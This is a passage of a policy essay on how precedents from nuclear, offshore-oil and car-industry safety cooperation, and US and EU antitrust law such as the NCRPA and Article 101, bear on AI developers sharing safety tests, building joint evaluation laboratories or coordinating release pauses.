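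Utilities also had less to fear from sharing than AI developers do. When they founded INPO, most sold power in separate territories, so a utility that helped another plant usually wasn't helping a competitor. Oil companies were more worried. Michael Bromwich, then head of the offshore regulator, warned that they might resist INPO-style inspections that could reveal confidential technology. MWCC avoided most of this problem because companies can share a well cap without showing one another how they find or produce oil.

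### Joining before an accident

Both bodies were created after disasters, so they are weak evidence that AI developers would pool money before one. The accidents had shown every company that it could lose its business through another company's mistake. A government could create a similar incentive earlier by making a valuable permission depend on safety. The Oil Spill Commission noted that the government could require companies to join a safety institute before letting them drill on federal property. But governments had not required deepwater containment before Macondo, so this approach depends on regulators acting sooner than they usually do.

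INPO has not yet shown that it can attract nuclear companies founded after the Three Mile Island accident. Camacho reports that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Another, Oklo, hoped to join soon. An adviser to a third, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully to a system built around large reactors. Insurers may eventually persuade more of these companies to join, because insurers consult INPO's practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge.

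Newcomers may also have reason to distrust a body that established companies run. The blogger Devanney, in *Why is INPO far more effective*, complains that the large utilities control INPO and do not want to welcome competitors. He adds that a plant's dues are about as large as its liability insurance premium. Letting companies satisfy a regulator through more than one body, as oil companies could with MWCC and Helix, would reduce this danger. But competing inspectors might also win customers by being lenient. That is less of a risk with a capping stack, because it has to pass a pressure test.

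INPO's secrecy is harder to defend, because people who live near a nuclear plant cannot find out its grade. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has at times criticised INPO for inspecting some plants without enough rigour, and has questioned whether an industry-funded body can be impartial. INPO's defenders can answer that operators admit more when their words will not end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit. INPO also meets the NRC four times a year and tells it about serious problems at particular plants, and the NRC does its own inspections.

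That answer works only if the regulator remains strong enough to find problems on its own. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's reviews are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Nieh has also defended plans for fewer government inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. At Peach Bottom, INPO's private warnings had not been enough, and the NRC acted on information from whistleblowers. A shared AI evaluator, or the standards body that AI developers are planning, could keep most results confidential but commit in advance to reporting any grade below a fixed level to the government. This would avoid the need to ask a failing member to pass on the bad news, as Pate did.

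Companies that build such a body also need to know that their cooperation is legal. The Oil Spill Commission wrote that oil executives would want assurances that nobody could later base an antitrust claim on a joint safety effort. The Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (2010) shows that MWCC's founders had already notified the government under that act (the NCRPA), four weeks after announcing their plan. If someone sued over the venture and won, the filing could limit the award to the actual loss, rather than the triple damages that US antitrust law normally allows.

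## Car makers are prosecuted for joint work on cleaner engines

MWCC's founders had good reason to be careful about antitrust law. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued American car makers over their joint work on pollution controls, even though the federal government had encouraged them to cooperate. In 2021 the European Commission, which enforces the EU's competition rules, fined Volkswagen and BMW over an agreement that grew out of technical talks about cleaner diesel cars. In both cases the companies started with research that the public wanted, and the authorities objected to their later agreements about how to use it.

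### The smog case

Car exhaust caused about 60 percent of American air pollution in the late 1960s, according to Time's *Autos cooperation or conspiracy*. The car makers worked on the problem through their trade group, the Automobile Manufacturers Association. In July 1955 they signed a cross-licensing agreement to share patents on pollution controls.

The car makers also exchanged research. The *Modified Final Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 1982), a later version of the settlement, lists more than 150 technical reports that members prepared or exchanged in the two years before October 1969. General Motors described a charcoal canister for controlling fuel vapour, and Toyota described catalytic converters. Other reports covered how to measure exhaust gases.

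Much of this resembles the sharing at SEMATECH. But on December 17, 1968, American Motors, Chrysler, Ford and General Motors each presented the emission controls planned for their 1970 cars. A company that knows what its rivals will install next year can tell that it doesn't need to install anything better. The titles of these reports don't prove that the companies agreed on anything, but they show how easily research meetings can turn into discussions of future products.

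The Justice Department accused the four companies and their association of conspiring to eliminate competition in developing, making and installing pollution controls. It named seven smaller manufacturers as co-conspirators but did not sue them. According to The Pop History Dig, the department claimed the conspiracy lasted from 1953 to 1969, and the suit became known as the "smog conspiracy" case.

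Car makers might have wanted such an agreement to avoid costs they couldn't pass on to buyers. Suppose a device adds $50 to the cost of a car and few buyers will pay extra for it. The first company to install it loses money on every car. It also shows regulators that the device works, so they can require it on all cars and impose the same cost on every other company. If the companies all agree to wait, they all avoid the cost. Katz and Ordover's model predicts that firms will cut back in this way when one firm's progress hurts the others.

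Sharing patents can make waiting even easier, since a company gains less from inventing something first if its rivals can use it too. The department also accused the companies of eliminating competition in buying patents from outsiders. An independent inventor would normally hope Ford and Chrysler would bid against each other, but if they first agree on what the patent is worth, the inventor in effect faces a single buyer.

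The government's case ended without a trial, so the court never decided whether the allegations were true. A grand jury had investigated for 18 months without indicting anyone, as the same district court recounted in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970). The department brought a civil case instead and settled it after eight months of negotiation. States, counties and cities asked the court to reject the settlement, or at least make the companies admit liability. Either outcome could have helped them win triple damages in their own suits. The companies refused to admit anything.

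The court approved the settlement in October 1969 and left the grand jury evidence with the Justice Department, where people suing the companies could ask for it. The Supreme Court affirmed the ruling in March 1970 in *City of New York v. United States*. Private plaintiffs also sued. In *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, the companies argued that the court could act only against threatened conduct, which the settlement had already prohibited.

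The car makers had innocent explanations for slow progress. General Motors et al.'s *Separate Appendix to Defendants' Supplemental Memorandum* (1971), which their lawyers compiled when several states sued them, reprinted a government explanation of the technical problem. Adding air to the fuel mixture reduces carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel but increases nitrogen oxides. With enough air, all three could in theory be low, but most engines would misfire or stall. The appendix also included a commendation of the four companies for contributing to California's emissions programme.

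Another document in the appendix is less helpful to them. In 1970 Congress ordered cuts of 90 percent in car emissions by the middle of the decade. The Environmental Protection Agency reported in July 1971 that car makers had significantly increased their research since that order, and that their laboratories had reached lower emissions within six months. The car makers could probably have done more earlier. But the settlement and the new law came within about a year of each other, so it is hard to say how much of the extra effort came from renewed competition rather than the legal deadlines.

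### Thirteen years to separate research from delay

The 1969 settlement was a consent decree, a court order whose terms both sides accept. It barred the companies from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). The decree made collusion harder, but it also stopped the companies from sharing knowledge that could have made cars cleaner.

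In August 1981 the court approved a request by the Justice Department and the companies to relax the decree. The Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, objected that the department had skipped the legally required steps of explaining the change, discussing alternatives and inviting public comments. The court agreed in November and cancelled its approval. It also ordered the companies to describe their contacts with federal officials about relaxing the decree.

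The parties tried again, and the court entered the modified judgment in November 1982. The companies could now make otherwise lawful agreements for joint research on pollution controls. They still could not agree to delay installing the controls or to restrict one another's decisions about when to install them. They could send regulators a joint statement, but could not agree to withhold their individual views. One company could therefore still tell a regulator that a stricter standard was feasible while the others said it was not.

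The judgment treated some agreements as suspicious without banning them. If companies agreed to share future patents, limit publicity about their research or jointly assess the value of an outsider's patent, they had to send a copy of the agreement to the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. The division could still sue later, even if it had not objected at the time. The car makers also had to give royalty-free licenses to their older shared patents to anyone who asked, and their trade association had to give the Environmental Protection Agency copies of the technical reports. The judgment was due to expire after five years.

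### Smaller tanks for German diesels

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides. Selective catalytic reduction (SCR) can remove up to about 90 percent of them by injecting AdBlue, a urea solution, into the exhaust. The car carries the AdBlue in a separate tank, which drivers dislike having to refill.

The size of the tank therefore affects how clean the car can be. An 8-litre tank that has to last 10,000 km allows 0.8 litres of AdBlue for every 1,000 km. To inject 50 percent more and make the exhaust cleaner, a company would have to fit a 12-litre tank or ask drivers to refill the 8-litre one about every 6,700 km.

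Engineers from Daimler, BMW, Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche met regularly in a group called the "circle of five". On June 25, 2009, the companies agreed to use AdBlue tanks of 8 to 10 litres, enough for about 10,000 km, according to the law firm Portolano's *For the first time, the European Commission fines car manufacturers for collusion*. They thought tanks this size would let most cars meet the legal limits. In 2011 they agreed on smaller tanks, although they expected the limits might become stricter. They also told one another how much AdBlue they expected their cars to consume.

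The Commission concluded that the companies could clean exhaust better than the law required but had agreed not to compete on doing so. According to its announcement, which CleanTechnica republished as *European Commission Fines Car Manufacturers €875 Million For Antitrust Violations*, the exchanges had removed each company's uncertainty about whether the others would exceed the legal minimum. Margrethe Vestager, the competition commissioner, called the case an example of "how legitimate technical cooperation went wrong".

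The companies had argued that they organised the meetings in a way that avoided competition problems. But Portolano reports that car makers advertised environmental performance, and that internal documents showed they thought customers cared about refilling. This made it hard to argue that the subject was purely technical.

Daimler had reported the cartel to the Commission and paid nothing, avoiding a fine of about €727 million. Volkswagen paid €502 million and BMW €373 million, according to OCCRP's *EU Fines VW, BMW $1B for Antitrust Violations* (2021). Volkswagen would have paid more than €900 million without a 45 percent reduction for helping the investigation. All the companies got 10 percent off for settling and 20 percent off because this was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on a restriction of technical development.

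These rewards should worry any pool member tempted to go beyond legal cooperation, because another member that thinks the agreement has become illegal can save hundreds of millions of euros by being the first to report the others.

Unlike the American companies, the German ones admitted taking part in order to settle the case, so the Commission did not have to prove it against a full defence. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory*, the original 2019 charges covered exhaust cleaning from 2006 and included particle filters for petrol cars. The Commission later dropped the filter charges because it did not have enough evidence.

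It is also unclear how much dirtier the agreement made the cars. In *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers*, BMW Group maintains that it did not follow the agreement. It says that its tanks were always well above the agreed sizes and that the Commission recognised this. The Commission did not determine whether the companies' cars had cleaned exhaust better than the law required. It didn't need to, because it treated the agreement as a restriction "by object", a category that includes price fixing. BMW could therefore owe €373 million without the Commission having to prove that the agreement had any harmful effect.

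### What the German car makers could do together

Because the case was the first of its kind, the European Commission also told the companies which parts of their cooperation it would not pursue. *Case AT.40178* (2021), a letter from its competition department dated the day of the fines, covers eight kinds of joint work.

| Joint work | Why the department did not object |
|---|---|
| Software platform for dosing AdBlue | Each company adds its own settings for each car model |
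| Focusing joint development on liquid SCR systems | Each company can still develop and sell other technologies |
| Standard filler neck for the tank | Every bottle and pump fits, which saves money |
| Specifications for parts | They set a minimum, and each company can demand more |
| Quality standards for AdBlue | Producers can sell one product for all the cars |
| Warnings that the tank needs refilling | Customers probably don't choose a car for its warnings |
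| Planning a supply network for AdBlue | The companies share only anonymous, combined data on demand |
| A common position on future laws | It must not become a way to coordinate what they sell |

The department accepted quite close cooperation. The companies could write software together and choose which technology to develop jointly. The department accepted the software partly because each company still decided how its own cars would use it, and the parts specifications because companies could exceed the minimum. The tank agreement, by contrast, restricted what each company did with the shared technology.

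The letter gives the department's views and is not a formal Commission decision, but the Commission's later guidelines on cooperation between competitors take a similar position. According to Slaughter and May's *European Commission clarifies sustainability rules in revised horizontal guidelines*, the guidelines give this example of a restriction by object: an agreement to limit technology to the legal minimum instead of cooperating on something more ambitious.

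### Sharing a technology without limiting its use

The modified American judgment and the Commission's letter set nearly the same rule. Rivals may share the cost of a technology, but they may not agree on how little of it to use or how late to introduce it. The American case was mainly about delay and the European one about quantity. Both cases ended in settlements, so the rule comes from terms that the authorities demanded and the companies accepted without a full trial.

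A shared evaluation suite for AI models could resemble either kind of agreement. Suppose four developers pay for 300 tests and agree to run all of them before every release. If each remains free to run more, the suite resembles the car makers' minimum specifications for parts. If they agree that nobody will run or publish any other tests, their agreement looks much more like the one on tanks. A developer might want this restriction to avoid being embarrassed by a more careful rival.

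Exchanging plans could also cause legal trouble. Developers can compare methods for detecting a dangerous ability without revealing how many weeks of testing each intends to do before its next release. A developer that learns its rivals plan two weeks of testing has less reason to do six. The German companies were prosecuted partly for exchanging this sort of information, in their case how much AdBlue they expected their cars to use. An independent evaluator could reduce the risk by collecting such figures and publishing only totals, although totals from three or four developers would still reveal a lot about each one's plans.

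Developers also can't assume that safety work will stay precompetitive. If customers start choosing models partly for their safety, and developers advertise their safety results, an agreement about safety becomes an agreement about something they compete on. Competition authorities can scrutinize advertising too. The UK government's *Anti-competitive conduct in relation to vehicle recycling and advertising of recycling-related features* (2025) is a competition decision about how the motor industry handled both recycling and the advertising of it.

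Antitrust officials can investigate companies even for agreeing to do more than the law requires. In 2019 the US Justice Department opened an inquiry into Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen after they agreed with California to meet stricter emissions limits than the federal government was planning. It closed the inquiry in February 2020 without bringing a case.

The smog and diesel cases don't settle whether AI developers could agree to hold back a model that fails a safety test. The car makers allegedly delayed or limited pollution controls, while the developers would be delaying a product until it was safer. That is a better reason for an agreement, but the agreement would still take away each company's freedom to decide when to release a model. Developers could lower their legal risk by paying for the test together and deciding separately how to act on the result. That would give them a better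 test, but a developer afraid of falling behind could still release a model that failed it.

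## How US and EU antitrust law treats pooled research

US and EU statutes and guidelines, much like the car makers' settlements, distinguish sharing research from agreeing on what to sell or when. Their detailed terms determine how much of a joint evaluation laboratory's work the law would protect.

### What section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits any "contract, combination in the form of trust or otherwise, or conspiracy" that restrains trade.

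A court has to find an agreement before it can find a violation. If the chief executives of two developers promise each other by phone to delay their models, the companies have an agreement, even if nobody signs a document. They have no agreement if one delays a model because it seems dangerous and the other then decides on its own to do the same. Felstead notes that courts have refused to treat companies as conspirators merely because they watch one another and act alike.

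The court then has to decide whether the agreement is unreasonable. Courts normally judge joint research under the rule of reason, because the companies are combining money and staff to make something. They sometimes apply that test even to limits on output, if the product could not exist without an agreement between rivals. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court noted that colleges cannot play football against one another unless they agree on the rules. The NCAA still lost, because its members had also agreed to limit how many games appeared on television.

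The Justice Department can bring civil or criminal cases under the act. The FTC, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also sue over anticompetitive agreements, and private plaintiffs bring most antitrust suits. An independent evaluator that lost its customers to a joint AI laboratory, or a small developer that could not afford to join it, might sue for treble damages, which are three times the proven loss. A friendly administration in Washington therefore cannot remove all of the risk.

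### Safety does not excuse a limit on competition

Developers who agreed to slow down would probably say they did it for public safety. The Supreme Court rejected that kind of defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that engineers who won work by bidding low would cut corners and leave the public with unsafe buildings and bridges.

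The Court answered that Congress had already chosen competition as the national policy. Under the rule of reason, judges ask whether an agreement helps or harms competition, not whether competition is a good idea. Engineers who thought competition was too dangerous in their profession had to persuade Congress.

This does not make joint safety work suspect. A shared test can give customers better information and help every developer improve its product, and both benefits count in its favour under the rule of reason. But if companies argued that they agreed to stop racing because AI models are too dangerous to race over, their argument would be uncomfortably close to the one the engineers made.

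In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a business lobby's survey of antitrust experts, one respondent thought the decision arguably bars courts from weighing lost competition against safety. The same expert worried that if courts did weigh the two, companies could offer other social goals as excuses. Whether the decision goes that far is open to dispute, because the engineers had no joint project, only a ban on bidding. A court might be more patient with a short delay that was part of a real testing programme.

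### How the NCRPA protects joint research

Congress passed the first version of the National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA) in 1984, because companies complained that the threat of lawsuits was holding back American technology. It later extended the act to joint production and to organisations that write technical standards. A group of developers would use it roughly as follows:

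1. They check that their project counts as a joint venture. The definition covers two or more parties that come together to study something systematically, run experiments, test prototypes, or collect and analyse research information. They may build and run a facility to do it.
2. They sign a written contract.
3. Within 90 days, they notify the Justice Department and the FTC. A research venture has to name its members and describe its nature and objectives.
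4. The government publishes a short notice in the Federal Register, its official journal, within 30 days of receiving the filing.
5. Whenever a member joins or leaves, or the project changes, the venture files an update within 90 days.

If four developers sign on March 1, they have until May 30 to file. If they file on March 15, their protection against treble damages starts when the government publishes the notice, or on April 14 if it hasn't done so by then. The protection covers only suits that begin after that, so filing early shortens the period in which a suit could expose them to treble damages.

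According to the Department of Justice's *Filing a Notification Under the NCRPA*, the act's rule of reason guarantee and its special rules on legal fees apply to a joint venture even if it does not file a notification. A court therefore cannot condemn the venture's research under the per se rule and must consider the effects on competition in properly defined markets, including markets for research. Felstead points out that the act defines a joint venture broadly enough to include informal cooperation, but guarantees the rule of reason only to people "making or performing a contract". Developers who just talk regularly may not be covered.

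Filing limits what a successful plaintiff can collect. If an evaluator proves that the venture illegally cost it $20 million, it would ordinarily receive $60 million. If the venture has filed, the evaluator receives $20 million plus interest, which might add a few million. The same limit applies to claims under state antitrust laws.

A plaintiff that wins can also recover its legal costs. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15, Chapter 69*, a venture that wins can recover its own only if the claim was frivolous, unreasonable, unfounded or in bad faith. A venture that defeats a weak claim brought in good faith may therefore still have to pay its own legal costs.

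An open consortium can manage the act's paperwork. MLCommons, an AI consortium, has used the act since it filed in September 2020, and the government published its notice two weeks later. In August 2025 MLCommons reported 23 new members, many of them individuals and some as far away as Seoul, and said that membership remained open, according to the Department of Justice. MLCommons filed again the following January.

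### What the act leaves out

A filing under the NCRPA is not a licence. The agencies do not approve the venture, and they can still sue it. The act also leaves several activities out of its definition of a joint venture:

- exchanging information about costs, sales, prices or marketing, unless the venture reasonably needs it
- dividing up markets
- restricting how members make, market or supply their own products
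- stopping members from doing other research, or requiring them to do it

An excluded activity loses the act's protection but isn't automatically illegal. A court can apply the per se rule to it and award treble damages. This matters most for the restriction on supply, which almost exactly describes a joint delay in releasing models.

Standards work gets weaker protection than research. Filing limits the damages a standards organisation can owe, but not those owed by companies that help write the standard and are likely to profit from it. Developers who turned their shared tests into an industry standard might therefore have less protection from treble damages than the organisation.

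A venture that produces something, including a service, must also have its main production facilities in the United States to qualify for the limit on damages. Any foreign members must come from countries whose antitrust law treats American companies no worse than domestic ones. An evaluation laboratory that mainly did research would avoid these conditions, but one that sold testing to the whole industry might have to meet them.

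### The guidelines that the agencies withdrew

For more than two decades, companies could also consult the guidelines on collaboration among competitors that the Justice Department and the FTC issued in 2000. Under these guidelines, the agencies would accept a restriction that looked suspicious by itself if the companies were combining their activities in a way that made them more efficient and the restriction was reasonably necessary to achieve that. For example, two developers might share secret attack methods to build a better test and agree not to use each other's secrets for anything else. They probably wouldn't share the methods without such an agreement.

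The guidelines also contained "safety zones" for projects so unlikely to do harm that the agencies would presume them lawful. One covered collaborations whose members together had no more than 20 percent of the market. Another covered joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes for it.

Neither safety zone would have helped a large AI safety pool much. Four leading developers would probably have well over 20 percent of any market for frontier models. Suppose seven developers were each doing their own research on evaluations. If four of them joined forces, three independent efforts would remain and the research zone could apply, but it could not if a fifth joined. A pool meant to improve safety across the industry would try to include every developer, so it would lose this protection as it grew. Falling outside the safety zones did not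 make a project illegal, but its members had to rely on the ordinary antitrust analysis.

When the agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, they said the guidelines no longer gave reliable guidance for modern markets. They had no replacement ready. Mondaq's *FTC and DOJ Request Public Comments on the Development of New Competitor* reports that they instead encouraged businesses to review the statutes and case law. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now the agency's chair, voted against the withdrawal. Mondaq's *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input for Guidance on Business Collaborations* (2026) quotes him as saying that it "left millions of businesses in the dark".

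In February 2026, the agencies requested comments and mentioned data sharing and new technologies among the possible topics. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Seek Public Comment* (2026) indicated that any resulting guidance might build on the old guidelines.

The agencies were still working on the update in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). *The Prompt* asked a panel of antitrust experts, including former enforcers, what they wanted from the update, and several wanted the safe harbours back. One said the case law on exchanging information had been unclear when the agencies withdrew their earlier guidance and had become "murkier since".

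### Asking the Justice Department in advance

Companies can describe a specific plan to the Justice Department's Antitrust Division and request a business review letter. The Division normally replies that it does not currently intend to sue, that it will sue if the companies go ahead, or that it declines to state its intentions.

A favourable letter from the Justice Department describes only what the department intends at the time, so the department can change its position later. The letter also doesn't prevent private plaintiffs from suing. But it makes a government case much less likely, and companies would be foolish to ignore an unfavourable one. The FTC issues advisory opinions under a similar procedure.

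Felstead wrote in 2025 that nothing seemed to prevent frontier developers from requesting a letter, but they hadn't done so. He suggested they might fear that the department would decline to state its intentions. The developers would then have drawn attention to their plan and learned nothing. They would also have to describe the plan in some detail, which is easier with a finished contract for a joint laboratory than with a vague wish to cooperate more.

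### European law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements between companies that restrict competition by object or effect. It explicitly covers agreements that limit technical development. The European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW for this kind of restriction.

The same article allows an agreement that meets four conditions. The agreement must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress, and it must give consumers a fair share of the benefit. Its restrictions must be indispensable, and the companies must still face competition for a substantial part of the products concerned. Companies generally judge for themselves whether they meet these conditions, so European law has no close equivalent of an NCRPA filing. European plaintiffs can't collect treble damages, but the Commission can fine a company up to 10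 percent of its worldwide turnover.

Joint research can avoid this analysis if it falls under the research block exemption, Regulation 2023/1066. A block exemption approves a whole category of agreements in advance. Competitors can generally use this one if their combined share of the relevant market is no more than 25 percent. All of them must also have access to the final results. But some restrictions, including price fixing and most limits on output or sales, remove the exemption from the entire agreement.

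Whether four frontier developers could use the exemption depends on which market counts. If it is the market for frontier models and each developer has 15 percent, their combined share is 60 percent, far above the limit. If it is the market for AI evaluations, their share might be small, since they mostly test models for themselves. A careful lawyer wouldn't rely on the second market definition alone. An agreement above the limit may still be legal, but the developers have to satisfy the four conditions without relying on the exemption.

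According to the regulation's recitals, which Felstead quotes, joint research should do the most good when the partners contribute complementary skills or assets. Frontier developers have rather similar skills, but each would contribute access to its own models, which the others lack.

The Commission's 2023 horizontal guidelines explain how it judges cooperation between competitors, including research that falls outside the exemption. They are fairly favorable to technical standards, which normally cause no problem if anyone affected can take part in setting them, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply, and outsiders can get access on fair terms. Developers could run a shared set of tests on nearly the same principles.

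### A joint laboratory, clause by clause

Suppose developers A, B, C and D set up a non-profit laboratory to test their models for dangerous abilities. Each promises to contribute for five years. Their lawyers might sort the draft contract like this:

| Term in the contract | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory develops tests that all members can use | Safe | The NCRPA covers joint research and testing |
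| Any developer can join on the same terms | Safe | Rivals cannot easily complain of exclusion |
| The laboratory publishes its methods | Safe | Outsiders can use and improve them |
| Members pay in proportion to their sales | Needs care | Rivals might see one another's sales figures |
| The laboratory tests unreleased models | Needs care | Rivals might learn about future products |
| Members share a testing calendar | Needs care | Rivals might work out release dates |
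| Members may not run any other tests | Dangerous | It restricts their independent research |
| Members delay any model that fails | Dangerous | It restricts what they supply |

"Safe" means only that the term is unlikely to cause trouble by itself. Under US law, courts would automatically apply the rule of reason to the shared tests, and the members could limit their exposure to damages by filing notice. Open membership and published methods make the project easier to defend, because it is then less likely to harm smaller developers or independent evaluators. The laboratory would not have to publish everything. For example, it could explain how it scores a model's ability to help with a biological weapon without releasing the test questions.

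Dues based on sales pose a small problem, which a laboratory with a formula like SEMATECH's could easily solve by having an outside accountant collect the sales figures and tell each member only what it owes.

Unreleased models pose a harder problem, because the laboratory would have to examine them to do its job. The NCRPA doesn't cover exchanges of information about members' own production unless the venture reasonably needs them. The laboratory's permanent staff reasonably need access to A's new model, but B's engineers don't. If B lends staff to the laboratory, as SEMATECH's members did, those people should not have access to A's model, and A should get the detailed results first. The other members might receive only a general description of the danger and how to test for it.

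The laboratory's booking calendar could reveal when members plan to release their models. If everyone knows that members test about six weeks before release, and A has booked the first week of April, B can expect A's model in the middle of May. B might hurry to release its own model first, or slow down because it has more time than it thought. Either way, B is no longer deciding independently. To prevent B from seeing anything unusual before a release, the laboratory could keep bookings secret or give every member the same number of testing days each month, whether or not it uses them.

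A ban on other tests would be hard to justify, since members could share the laboratory's tests without it. It would fall outside the NCRPA, which excludes restrictions on members' other research. It would also resemble the German car makers' agreement on AdBlue tanks. A ban on advertising test results would fall outside the act too, because the act excludes agreements that restrict marketing.

If the contract required a member to wait 60 days before releasing a model that fails, the NCRPA would not cover that term. A customer who proved that the delay had illegally cost it $20 million could collect $60 million, even though the members had filed properly. The members could ask for the rule of reason by arguing that the delay was a necessary part of the testing. But the laboratory can measure a model's abilities whether or not its owner later releases it. Even if the court did apply the rule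 of reason, the members would still have to deal with *Professional Engineers*. In Europe, a clause that limited sales could deprive the whole contract of the block exemption.

### Other ways to hold back a model

Developers would have to arrange a delay differently. The AI governance researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme under which developers would stop work on dangerous models until they had adequate precautions. Felstead examines four versions of it.

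Under voluntary pausing, each developer decides alone whether to pause, though the public may press it to do so. This raises little antitrust concern because the developers have made no agreement. A jointly funded laboratory would be compatible with this approach. It might publish its test results, so that a developer that released a model that had failed would have to explain why to its customers.

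Under a pausing agreement, developers promise one another to stop when a model fails. Felstead sees a considerable risk that courts would hold such an agreement illegal per se.

Alternatively, each developer could sign a separate contract with the same auditor and promise to pause when the auditor reports a failure, including a failure by a competitor. This would have much the same effect as an agreement among the developers, because A would still have to stop if B's model failed. Felstead thinks that an independent auditor with objective tests might help the developers argue for the rule of reason, but he does not think it would settle the matter. A promise to pause only when a developer's own model fails would probably be easier to defend, though a court might still suspect an agreement if all four signed identical contracts in the same week.

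A government-required pause is the safest version legally, because developers that stop to comply with a law or regulation are not violating antitrust law.

OpenAI's charter, as Felstead quotes it, commits the company to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. This promise could raise antitrust problems. OpenAI could decide on its own to stop competing, but a rival would presumably have to accept its assistance, and the two companies would then have an agreement under which one of them stopped competing. The charter leaves the details to later agreements, so nobody can yet say whether those agreements would be legal.

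### Does the law need to change?

Felstead thinks courts would probably uphold most joint safety work under the rule of reason. He argues that companies may still avoid lawful projects because an investigation or a lawsuit would be expensive even if they won.

There is some evidence that antitrust concerns discourage safety cooperation. In 2024, Anthropic asked the government to clarify what safety cooperation the law allows. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) notes that when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models that were already public, and suggests that they may have feared regulators. That explanation is a guess, and companies also have plenty of commercial reasons to keep unreleased models from competitors, which a change in the law wouldn't remove.

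He proposes that Congress amend the NCRPA to cover pauses, provided that companies agree on them through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process and can link them to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered vulnerability. He also proposes that Congress copy the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which created an antitrust exemption for companies that exchange information about cyber threats.

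The Law Reform Institute drafted a bill of the second kind in May 2025, the Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act. It would exempt exchanges of information or assistance meant to prevent, investigate or reduce a risk from frontier models, though the Justice Department and the FTC could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. "Assistance" is a broad word, and courts would have to decide whether it included an agreement to slow down.

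Felstead recognises that Congress may not act. The agencies could instead issue new guidelines with a safe harbour for AI safety research, or a policy statement like the one they published on cybersecurity in 2014. The Justice Department could also invite developers to request business review letters. These measures would be quicker, but a later administration could reverse them.

Other lawyers think developers can already do most of what they need to. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests.

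Most of the experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in November 2026 also opposed an exemption. The Chamber had asked how the law should treat an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities, a harder question than whether rivals may share tests. Six of the seven respondents whose answers it published rejected an exemption. Four of those six wanted guidance or thought it might be useful, and two of the four suggested business review letters. The seventh wanted an exemption or guidance for any explicit coordination.

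Respondents gave different reasons. One recalled that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another thought the government should regulate AI directly, because the major developers had already shown that they do not act on incentives to keep the world safe. A third suggested a standard-setting organisation, which could work under current law. The Chamber didn't name the respondents, and seven answers are too few to represent the profession. But the objection about standards is serious, since companies that write a safety rule together can choose one that only large companies can afford to meet.

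The critics seem to be right about the joint laboratory. The NCRPA already applies the rule of reason to its shared tests and limits damages once the members file notice. A business review letter could deal with much of the remaining doubt about unreleased models and calendars. Felstead's case for new legislation is stronger for pauses, which the act excludes. New guidelines could only partly protect them, because a customer could still sue over a joint pause even if the agencies promised not to.

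## What AI developers have pooled so far

Frontier developers have pooled some resources despite antitrust law. Since 2023 they have set up a fund for safety research, agreed to warn one another about dangerous discoveries, tested each other's models and paid into grants that other organisations run. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a joint standards body. Two weeks later, six companies promised the White House they would bring in outside auditors. The sums are still small, and the biggest safety fund that several developers have paid into would have covered SEMATECH's running costs for about two months.

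### A joint fund of about $10 million

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In October 2023 the founders announced the AI Safety Fund. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, the four companies and four philanthropic donors together committed over $10 million. The donors were the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

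The announcement did not say how much each contributor gave. If the companies alone had funded the first $10 million in equal shares, each would have paid $2.5 million, less than the $3 million that each drug company committed to the SNP Consortium in 1999. The $10 million was not entirely secure at first, because the Packard Foundation intended to contribute but had not formally committed any money, according to a footnote in OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023).

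The founders also expected contributions from other partners, but there is little sign of any large ones. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page, which lists news up to December 2025, still gives the fund's size as "$10 million+" and discusses how to use the remaining money.

The companies could afford far more than the fund's original $10 million. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors in September 2026, at least 3,000 times that amount.

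The founders wanted the fund to pay mainly for new evaluations and better red teaming. Its grants go to independent researchers at universities, research institutes and startups. The first round came in April 2024. In June 2025 the Forum described grants for research on the biological risks of AI, and that December it announced a new group of grantees. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks in safety and security research.

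Most of this work is precompetitive, so rivals had little to lose by funding it together. Free riding doesn't seem to have been a serious obstacle either, since a developer that gave nothing would have saved only a few million dollars. That small saving may also explain why the fund is weak evidence of whether the same companies would share a bill of several hundred million.

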